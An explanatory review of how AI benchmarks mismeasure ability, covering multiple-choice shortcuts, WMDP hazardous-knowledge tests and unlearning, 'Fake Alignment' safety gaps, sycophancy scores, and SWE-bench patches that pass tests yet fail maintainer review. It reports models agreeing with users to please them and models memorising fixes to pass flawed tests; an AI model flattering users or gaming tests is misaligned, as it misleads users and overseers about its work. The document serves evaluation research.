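Chandak and colleagues compare the difficulty of choosing, verifying and producing answers by asking whether a perfect solver of one task could also solve another. A perfect verifier, which can tell whether any proposed answer is correct, can solve every multiple-choice question by checking the options one at a time. A perfect chooser relies on one of the options being correct, so it may fail to reject a wrong answer shown on its own. If a question has exactly one correct answer, a perfect producer, which can answer the open question, can also verify a proposed answer by comparing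 it with its own. For these questions, producing is therefore at least as hard as verifying, which is harder than choosing. This makes multiple choice strictly easier than the open question, as a rule-out argument requires.

Choosing an answer can be harder than producing one when a question has many correct answers. Chandak and colleagues compare producing an answer to throwing a dart. A bigger board is easier to hit, but its exact edge can still be hard to locate. Similarly, if nearly any sensible reply counts as correct, a model can easily produce one and still struggle to tell good replies from bad ones. Most mathematics problems have one answer, while questions about how to treat people have many, which may explain why the two kinds of test give opposite results.

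### Answering without seeing the question

To measure how much the options reveal about the correct answer, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the answer without seeing the question. Where a benchmark had no separate training set, they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half.

Some of the model's correct answers were lucky guesses. If a model can identify the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses on the others with a chance c of being right, its score is s + (1 − s) × c. The last column of the table gives the value of s calculated from this formula.

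| Test | Options | Chance | Score from options alone | Share identified, after removing luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU is a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, was meant to be harder, partly because it raised the number of options from four to ten, with GPT-4 Turbo writing the extra wrong answers. This lowered the expected score from random guessing from 25% to 10%, but the score a model could get from the options alone rose slightly. Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written wrong answers generally make it easier to pick the right option without the question. On MMMU-Pro, where each question comes with an image, their model got half of the answers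 right without the image or the question.

TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. Each question originally had four options, and two researchers found that picking the odd one out gave a high score. The designers responded with a version that has only one wrong answer, so there is no odd one out. The trained model still scored 83% on it, so other shortcuts evidently remain.

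The experiment shows that a model can score 41% on MMLU-Pro without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. It doesn't show that models normally answer this way. Before its training on options, the same Qwen3-4B model scored only 23% when it saw the options alone, and a model that can read the question may not need shortcuts.

### Comparing each method with correct grading

Chandak and colleagues next asked how well a model's multiple-choice result on a question predicts whether it can answer that question without the answer choices. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. A program can reliably check the answers to these problems, and other researchers had already written a multiple-choice version.

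One proposed replacement for multiple-choice questions is *answer matching*. The model under test gets the question without options and writes an answer. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same thing as the reference answer. The second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, and may only have to match 0.5 with one half.

The table shows how closely each method agreed with the correct grading, question by question. The measure is Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

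| Method | Agreement with correct grading |
|---|---|
| Picking the option to which the model gives the highest probability, with no options shown | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grading the written answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model | 0.97 |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

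In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the correct grading, the model had picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer. The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, very close to the 52% or so from answer matching, but its agreement with the correct grading was only 0.43. It had marked many of the model's incorrect answers as correct. An evaluator who compared only the averages would have concluded that the true-or-false method worked.

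The researchers repeated the comparison on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. No program can check these answers, so two people graded about 800 responses for each benchmark. Answer matching by recent models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Without answer options, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 percentage points across the models tested, and the best of these mid-2025 models scored 60%. Several of OpenAI's chat models also moved up the rankings, while a version of Llama 70B that had learned from DeepSeek's R1 fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Multiple-choice scores are therefore unreliable even for deciding which of two models is better.

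Evaluating models on open answers with answer matching cost no more overall than using multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they saw options, often solving the problem first and then going through the options one by one. The main limitation of answer matching is that it needs questions with a single correct answer. Many multiple-choice questions are too vague to answer without their options, and when Chandak and colleagues removed these, they lost more than half of the questions and kept mostly science and mathematics. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

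### A stand-in for weapons knowledge

Multiple choice is particularly attractive to researchers who study dangerous knowledge because they can publish an answer key of letters but not a set of expert instructions. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. The benchmark is meant to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to test *unlearning*, the removal of particular knowledge from a model after training.

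WMDP replaces the target task with a proxy in two ways. First, the questions leave out the most dangerous facts and cover knowledge that leads up to them, is closely related to them or forms one part of them. Experts reviewed the questions and removed any that seemed too sensitive. Second, the model picks from given answers and doesn't have to write its own or act on it.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a workable sequence of steps. They are right to use an easier variant to rule out danger rather than to establish it.

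They also tested one of the two substitutions, the use of published questions in place of more sensitive ones. While writing the questions, they had removed 122 on biology for being too sensitive and kept them as a private test. They ran two models on both sets, before and after unlearning, and each model's accuracy was similar on the two sets. This is decent evidence that this substitution works, although it rests on two models. The comparison doesn't test the effect of the multiple-choice format, because the private questions were multiple-choice too.

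The multiple-choice format turned out to be a serious weakness. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing documents about hazardous biology from a model's training data would keep the model ignorant of the subject. A test that a model can pass by guessing well is of little use for this. On the study's 1,273 biology questions (the 2024 paper counts 1,520), always choosing the longest option scored 46%.

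O'Brien and colleagues then showed three models the WMDP-Bio answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%, compared with 25% for chance. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorized the answers, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. All three models chose the correct option on the same 405 questions, or 31.81% of the total. O'Brien and colleagues removed these and called the remaining 868 questions WMDP-Bio Robust.

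Luck explains only a small part of the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly. If the models had guessed independently, all three would have been right on about one question in 64, or about 20 in the whole set. Removing the 405 also seems to have eliminated most of the problem. The totals imply that the three models scored about 34%, 29% and 27% on the other 868 questions without seeing them, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

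### What a score of 60% implies

Suppose that a model scores 60% on the full set of biology questions. To estimate what it knows, let b be the share of questions that it can answer from the options alone, and k the share of the other questions to which it knows the answer. If it guesses on the rest with a one-in-four chance, then

score = b + (1 − b) × (k + (1 − k)/4).

With a score of 0.60 and b = 0.32, this becomes

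0.60 = 0.32 + 0.68 × (0.25 + 0.75k),

and k comes to about 0.22. The model knows the answer to roughly 22% of the questions that require knowledge, or about 15% of the whole test. Someone who corrected only for four-way guessing, and ignored the shortcuts, would have put the figure at 47%.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The model gets every one of the blind-answerable questions right.
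- Its success on those questions is no evidence of knowledge.
- On every other question it either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all four options.

The first assumption is too strong, at least for small models. A model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on unfiltered data scored 73.33% on the 405 shortcut questions, 43.20% on the robust ones and 52.79% overall. Applying the formula to the overall score gives k = 8%, while working directly from the robust score gives 24%. If the model in the example also got only 73% of the shortcut questions right, its score of 60% would imply that it knew about 38% of the rest, not 22%. So 22% is best read as the low end of a range.

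The second assumption is also doubtful. When O'Brien and colleagues applied their stronger filter to the training data, the model's score on the shortcut questions fell from 73.33% to 49.14%, a much bigger drop than on the robust questions (43.20% to 34.68%). Removing biology from the training data shouldn't affect a habit such as picking the longest option. The unfiltered model was probably using some biology, for instance by recognizing that only one of the four options was a true statement, which takes real knowledge even if the model doesn't need the question.

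The third assumption is wrong in the other direction. A model that can only rule out two of the four options has an even chance of guessing correctly, so its score would overstate its knowledge, even on the robust questions.

The correction shrinks as scores rise. At a score of 90%, the formula gives 80% if it accounts for the shortcuts and 87% if it doesn't. Shortcuts therefore matter most for weak models and deliberately weakened ones, which are the models researchers compare when they test unlearning or data filtering. The stronger filter appeared to remove 12.9 points of hazardous knowledge on the full test, but it removed 8.5 on the robust questions.

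An odd result in the same study supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on documents full of deliberately false biology, hoping to reduce their knowledge of the subject further, but the scores of their filtered models often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough about how biology is written to guess better on the test.

### Recognising, recalling and picking the first option

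Changing the order of the options is a common way to catch guessing. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) used it on the WMDP biology questions with gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. The model answered 44.0% of the questions correctly on the ordinary test, but only 13.5% correctly under all 24 possible orders. Reordering is good at exposing a model that favours a particular letter, but it can't expose one that picks the longest option, because that option stays the longest in every order.

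Farrell and colleagues also found that, after they applied an existing unlearning method, the model chose option A on 62% of the questions, up from 25%. Unlearning had evidently disturbed how the model answers multiple-choice questions, so its low score doesn't by itself show that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues' argument that a low score implies missing knowledge is reasonable for a model in its normal state, but weaker for one altered by a procedure designed to lower the score.

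A multiple-choice test can also overstate what a model could tell a user. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) tried a training method that directly reduced the probability of the harmful answer. It strongly prevented the model from recalling the answer, but the model could still recognise it in a list. Sondej and Yang consider recognition alone much less harmful, but they took the gap as a warning that the method might fail in other ways.

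They also suspect that guessing distorts tests of whether unlearning lasts. In these tests, researchers retrain the model on related facts and see whether its score recovers. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 WMDP cybersecurity questions where retraining helped (52%), compared with 1 of the 7 others (14%). With so few questions, the evidence is weak, but if the pattern holds up, part of the apparent recovery in knowledge is better guessing.

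Test designers can limit guessing from the options in several ways. O'Brien and colleagues used a second version of WMDP in which the model never sees the options together, and the evaluator checks which one it assigns the highest probability. On MATH, this method's agreement with correct grading was close to zero, though it may work better for a small model that doesn't reason before answering. Other tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, keep the options but make the answer harder to guess from them. Asking for a written answer is the most direct remedy, but with hazardous subjects the evaluator then has to handle the dangerous text.

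### Safe models that choose unsafe answers

Evaluators use multiple choice to test conduct as well as knowledge. A question might ask which of several responses to a situation is acceptable. In the studies that compare multiple-choice and open-ended versions, models look less safe when given options, which suggests that options don't make every task easier.

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, were the first to point out that models score lower on multiple-choice safety questions than on open-ended ones. On existing safety tests, common models averaged 78.3% on multiple-choice questions and 94.94% on open-ended ones. The two formats used different questions, so the team built a matched set on fairness, personal harm, legality, privacy and civic virtue, with each question in both forms. For the answer options, they had a model write safe answers and used jailbreaks (prompts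 that get around a model's safety training) to produce unsafe ones.

All 14 models tested scored higher on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, averaging about 95% on the former and 51% on the latter. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell only from 100% to 96% when options were given, but Baichuan2-13B's fell from 100% to 45.33% and MOSS-SFT's from 94.67% to 10.67%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether these models were simply bad at multiple choice by giving them 100 science questions, also in both forms. The models averaged 76.2% with options and 81.53% without, a much smaller gap than on the safety questions. The researchers concluded that the models had memorised the style of a safe answer without understanding what makes an answer safe. They called this "fake alignment", though the term doesn't mean that a model is deceiving anyone.

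A further experiment fits their explanation. They trained two of the weakest models on the correct answers to the open questions. Both then scored 100% on those questions, but on the multiple-choice versions one gained only 12 points and the other lost 4.

The size of the gap is less reliable than its direction. *Fake Alignment* counted a multiple-choice safety question as passed only if the model chose correctly every time the options were rearranged. The paper describes this rule for the safety questions but not for the science ones. A similar rule lowered the score of Farrell and colleagues' small model from 44.0% to 13.5%. The models in *Fake Alignment* were all larger than that one, but several were still small by current standards, so part of the gap may come from models choosing letters inconsistently. The scores also imply that the safety set had only 75 questions.

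It isn't obvious which format is closer to the target task. An open question tests whether the model's own reply is harmful, and a bland reply or a refusal will usually pass. The multiple-choice version tests whether the model can judge between replies. Someone running a chatbot cares mainly about whether its own replies are harmful, but Wang and colleagues argue that judgment is equally important for agents, which have to choose between actions.

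### Matched tests on newer models

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) repeated the comparison with stronger models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each model answered 220 items from five benchmarks, with and without options. It answered each version once directly and once through a set-up in which three copies of the model answered and a fourth call combined their answers, for a total of 4,400 responses across all models. The set-up made little difference to the overall results, so the table combines its responses with the direct ones. The percentages are for safe or truthful answers on the first three benchmarks and correct answers on the last two.

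| Test | Items | With options | Without options | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion to please) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

In the table, removing the answer options lowered every model's score on MMLU, as Chandak and colleagues' results would suggest, but made every model look safer on the bias and sycophancy tests. An evaluator who assumed that multiple choice makes models look better would therefore correct the safety scores in the wrong direction. The ten control questions about AI are too few to show that format has no effect on such questions, since the margin of error runs from −16 to +15 points.

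The size of the change also varied between models. On the same 70 sycophancy questions, where a higher score means less sycophancy, removing the options raised Opus 4.6's score from 42.1% to 75.0%, but GPT-5.2's only from 57.1% to 60.0%. As a result, the least sycophantic of the five models was GPT-5.2 with options and Opus 4.6 without them.

Gringras stresses that these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring, because the two versions were scored differently. A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the written answers. A lenient judge could produce part of the apparent gain in safety. An AI audit of 30 written answers on the bias test found no sign of leniency, but no human rescored the written answers blind. Scoring also mattered elsewhere in the paper, where replacing the AI judge with a simple keyword search for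 refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four out of five findings. The gaps therefore don't show that a model's underlying behaviour changed.

Some of the test items may also be poor measures of bias. BBQ gives the model a short passage about people from different social groups. In some passages the right response is that the text doesn't say, and a biased model would probably fall back on a stereotype instead. Only about a fifth of the gap on BBQ came from those items. The rest came from passages that do contain the answer, where accuracy was 91.1% with options and 99.3% without. A model that gets one of these wrong has misread or overlooked something in the passage, which may have nothing to do with prejudice.

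On MMLU, three of the 50 questions referred to options that were no longer shown. Leaving them out reduced the multiple-choice advantage from 8.8 points to 6.0 when models answered directly, so some of the gap came from questions that no longer made sense. Chandak and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale and had to discard many items.

### Why the sign might reverse

Gringras suggests that answer options may lead a model to a bad answer as well as help it find a good one. The multiple-choice version of the sycophancy test lists the flattering answer, which the model would have to come up with itself in the open version. TruthfulQA fits this explanation, since its wrong options are popular misconceptions and it is the only test of factual accuracy in the table where models did better without options. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

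Chandak and colleagues' formal account suggests another reason why open safety questions are often easier than multiple-choice ones. An MMLU question usually has one correct answer, which a model must produce itself if the options are removed. An open safety question has an enormous number of acceptable answers, perhaps including "I'd rather not say", so almost any careful reply passes. The multiple-choice version still requires the model to tell safe behaviour from unsafe. On this view, a near-perfect score on open safety questions is weak evidence that a model can recognise unsafe behaviour.

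Both explanations are plausible, and they are compatible. Neither lets us predict results on tests for knowledge of weapons or for scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims), which Gringras didn't include. WMDP resembles MMLU in form, so its answer options probably inflate scores, and the blind-guessing results support this. A multiple-choice test of whether a model would deceive its developer could overestimate or underestimate that risk.

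The format can also change after the evaluator has chosen it. In the main part of the same study, Gringras ran six models on four safety benchmarks through different kinds of scaffolding. One kind splits each question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the results. It seemed to make the models less safe, as the share of safe answers fell from 75.9% to 68.6%, and from 83.5% to 64.2% on TruthfulQA.

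Gringras then examined the copies' prompts and found that the step that divided up the questions had almost always dropped the options. The copies were therefore answering open questions, and the final step had to turn their replies back into a letter. When Gringras put the options back into every prompt on a sample of 200 items, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. The restored prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, so the options alone may not explain the recovery. But much of the apparent loss of safety seems to have come from the software changing the test.

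## Automated tests in place of a maintainer's decision

Coding benchmarks seldom need multiple-choice options, because a program can run a model's code and check whether it works. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the change and may reject it because it doesn't solve the problem, breaks something else or is badly written. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice graded the same patches both ways. Its larger study used SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench.

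### What the screening removed

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because some of the original tasks were unfair. In one task, a user complained that a function ignored a setting. To pass the hidden tests, a model had to make the function issue a warning in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a correct fix. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vagueness and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. From the 540 or so that remained, it kept as many long tasks as it could and drew the rest at random to reach 500.

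GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise came from a larger share of short tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar length, as expected if the screening removed impossible tasks. The screening made the benchmark fairer to models, but removing vague issues also made it less like a maintainer's job, because users often write vague bug reports and a maintainer has to ask questions or work out what they mean.

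Most of the remaining tasks are short. Screeners estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each one. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 39% of the tasks were estimated at under 15 minutes and another 52% at between 15 minutes and an hour. Only three were estimated at more than four hours. The human fixes for the "under 15 minutes" tasks changed five lines on average. The estimates may be too low, since engineers who tried four of these tasks for METR took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Nearly half of all the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

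### Why OpenAI stopped reporting scores

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped publishing results on the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many unfair tests had survived the screening. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that were not in the issue, such as a particular name for a new function, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

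The other reason is contamination, since the bugs and their fixes have been public for years. Every model OpenAI examined could reproduce the human fix or specific wording from the issue for at least some tasks. Memorization can also help a model pass an unfair test. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't call for. GPT-5.2 added it after writing in its reasoning that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1.

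Scores kept rising anyway. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI, shows Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on September 1, 2026, with two other models above 96%. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark as saturated.

The 97% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI described the flawed tasks, about 82 or 16% of the benchmark, as extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or person to pass. But Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have memorized details of the fixes or become good at guessing what the hidden tests required, or the auditors may have been too pessimistic. Whichever explanations are right, the score is a poor estimate of how many unfamiliar bugs the model could fix.

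Scores from different evaluators don't always cover the same tasks either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests new models, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and runs only the 484 tasks that work on its own systems.

OpenAI's audit mostly concerned tests that reject good fixes. METR looked for the opposite error, in which tests accept a patch that a maintainer would turn down.

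### A pilot on 18 tasks

METR had a puzzle to explain. As Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recount in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, its experiment in the first half of 2025 found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they used AI tools. Yet METR's tests suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, could complete about half of software tasks that take a person an hour. (METR repeated the experiment later that year but considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers would no longer agree to work without AI.)

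One possible explanation was that automated tests made the model look more useful than it was. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported a small check of this idea. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the developer experiment. The tasks had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests the developers had written for their own fixes. Its patches passed those tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

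METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged that none could go into the project without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the automated tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one implemented the main function incorrectly.

Four patches is a very small sample. Even if reviewers would accept half of all test-passing patches, they would reject four in a row about 6% of the time. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair a patch that had passed the tests, a third of the time the original developer had taken for the whole job. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a patch can be mostly done even when it isn't mergeable.

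### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026 METR published a larger study that fixed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

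Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject, and used the 31 failing patches to check that assumption. Those patches covered 27 issues, and a maintainer wanted to accept a failing patch for only one of them.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, but they knew that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them not to reject a patch for lacking new tests. This favoured the agents, because all four test-passing patches in the pilot lacked them.

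Maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds, so METR measured how often they reject good work. It mixed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before in with the agents' patches, and the maintainers accepted 68% of these fixes. METR then divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

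METR gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the gap, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. Repeating the calculation with those values gives gaps of about 16 and 30 points, so the gap is real but its size is less certain than the standard error suggests. The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so that number may reflect one person's standards as much as the project's.

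The human baseline is also demanding because it consists of finished fixes, which developers could revise after reviewers commented, while each agent had one attempt and no feedback. METR says explicitly that it did not compare people and AI under equal conditions.

### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Low quality included code that was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

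The mix of problems in the patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches that passed did not fix the issue properly. Opus 4's acceptance rate was only a little higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its patches failed only on code quality, whereas the earlier model's had failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than the Anthropic models'.

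How much these rejections matter depends on the target task. A company that has to maintain its code for ten years needs tidy work, so the maintainers' decision is clearly the better measure for it. Someone writing malicious software or a script that will run only once may not care about style, so an automated test could be closer to their target task than a maintainer's review. However, a patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug is useless to everyone.

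METR also asked maintainers how close each patch was to being acceptable, then repeated the comparison with a lower standard, passing any patch the maintainer considered more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human fixes passed. The agents' scores were still only about half of their scores on the automated tests, so strictness about final details can't explain most of the gap.

Even a maintainer's approval is a proxy for code that keeps working. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Scott Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 agent-written pull requests accepted by popular open-source projects and 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The odds that an accepted change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. Agents and people may have taken on different kinds of work, so the ratio doesn't isolate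 code quality. But it isn't evidence that maintainers hold agents to an unfairly high standard.

### Is the gap growing?

A constant gap would matter less for forecasts than a growing one, because a forecaster could subtract it. In METR's main analysis, the automated score rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate. The standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

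The difference also depends on which data METR includes. Leaving out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it came out, cuts the difference to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the direction reverses, with maintainers' acceptance rising faster. METR calls the evidence weak, which is expected with only five models from a period of about 15 months.

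### How to calculate a time horizon

Success rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks, so they are hard to compare across benchmarks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a person needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Models usually finish much sooner than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

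The calculation starts with how long each task takes a person. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt the longer tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours. For 21 tasks they had to rely on their own estimates.

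They then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task, with a program deciding whether it had succeeded. Finally, they fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are chosen to fit the curve to the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

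Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes on these tasks, and its predicted success rate was 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes. Those two points imply a β very close to 1, so the formula simplifies to h / (h + t). For a four-hour task, the predicted chance of success is 59 / (59 + 240), or about 20%.

The curve describes an average over tasks. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

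### Fifty minutes or eight

In an appendix to the March 2026 study, METR calculated time horizons twice from the same patches, once using the automated tests to judge success and once using the maintainers' decisions. For the human times, it used the screeners' estimates, treating an estimate of 15 minutes to an hour as 30 minutes.

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
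|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by automated tests and about 8 minutes when graded by maintainers. GPT-5 ranked second by the tests but tied for last by the maintainers' decisions. Its horizon ranges from two minutes to more than two hours, the latter on METR's own tasks, depending on the tasks and who grades them.

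The ratio looks more dramatic than the underlying difference in success rates because of how the horizon depends on the odds of success. If a stricter grader divides a model's odds of success by k at every task length, the model's horizon shrinks by a factor of k^(1/β). A drop from 58% to 23%, the average success rates in METR's study, divides the odds by about 4.6. That shrinks the horizon by a factor of 4.6 if β is 1, and by a factor of 21 if β is 0.5, which means that success depends only weakly on task length.

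Length does seem to matter little for tasks this short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, human time hardly predicts how difficult a task is for AI. Those tasks were different from the ones in SWE-bench Verified, but if the pattern holds there too, much of the drop from 50 minutes to 8 is in a range where a small loss of ability shortens the time horizon by many minutes.

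The 8-minute and 50-minute horizons are rough estimates for other reasons too. The screeners estimated that more than 90% of the benchmark's tasks take under an hour, and METR warns that it had to extrapolate beyond the data to find some of the 50% points. Kwa and colleagues also found that the screeners underestimated times most for the easiest tasks. Correcting this would probably raise the 8-minute figure by a larger factor than the 50-minute one and narrow the ratio. METR also doesn't describe adjusting these horizons for the 68% baseline, so some of the gap may come from the maintainers' inconsistency.

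METR concludes that automated grading greatly overstates the horizon, but that the data are insufficient to determine whether it also overstates the horizon's growth rate. The confidence interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 to 2 months.

METR says the study does not establish that AI agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. It expects that better instructions would resolve many of the complaints about quality and conventions. Agents would presumably also do better if they could try again after receiving the maintainer's comments. The newest model in the study is Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, which scores 70% on Vals AI's leaderboard, compared with 97% for Opus 5. The gap could be much smaller for current models, but the automated score can't measure this because it is already near its maximum. The benchmark also can no longer provide a meaningful time horizon for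 the best models. Opus 5 solved 98% of the shortest tasks and 90% of those lasting one to four hours, so its success rate never comes near 50%.

### Cleaner than real work

METR calculates its published horizons from its own tasks, which are also easier variants. Kwa and colleagues list several ways these tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended it can be. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, its environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake rarely makes it fail the task.

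To measure the effect, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", such as unclear goals, limited resources or a need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. Success rates had risen about as fast on the messier tasks as on the less messy ones. This is mildly reassuring about the trend, but none of the tasks were as messy as writing a research paper.

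Training may widen the difference. AI companies train models by rewarding them for solving problems that a program can check. In a January 2026 list of the measure's limitations, one of the paper's lead authors at METR noted that any task that can be graded automatically can also be used for this training. Evaluators who want a test that doesn't overstate the models' abilities would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies' own, which is hard.

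METR's human times also come from people who were skilled but new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that hired engineers took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve five issues in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. At those rates, a task that takes a newcomer one hour would take a maintainer about 3 to 12 minutes. METR therefore advises reading a horizon as the time a new employee or freelancer would need, rather than someone who knows the project.

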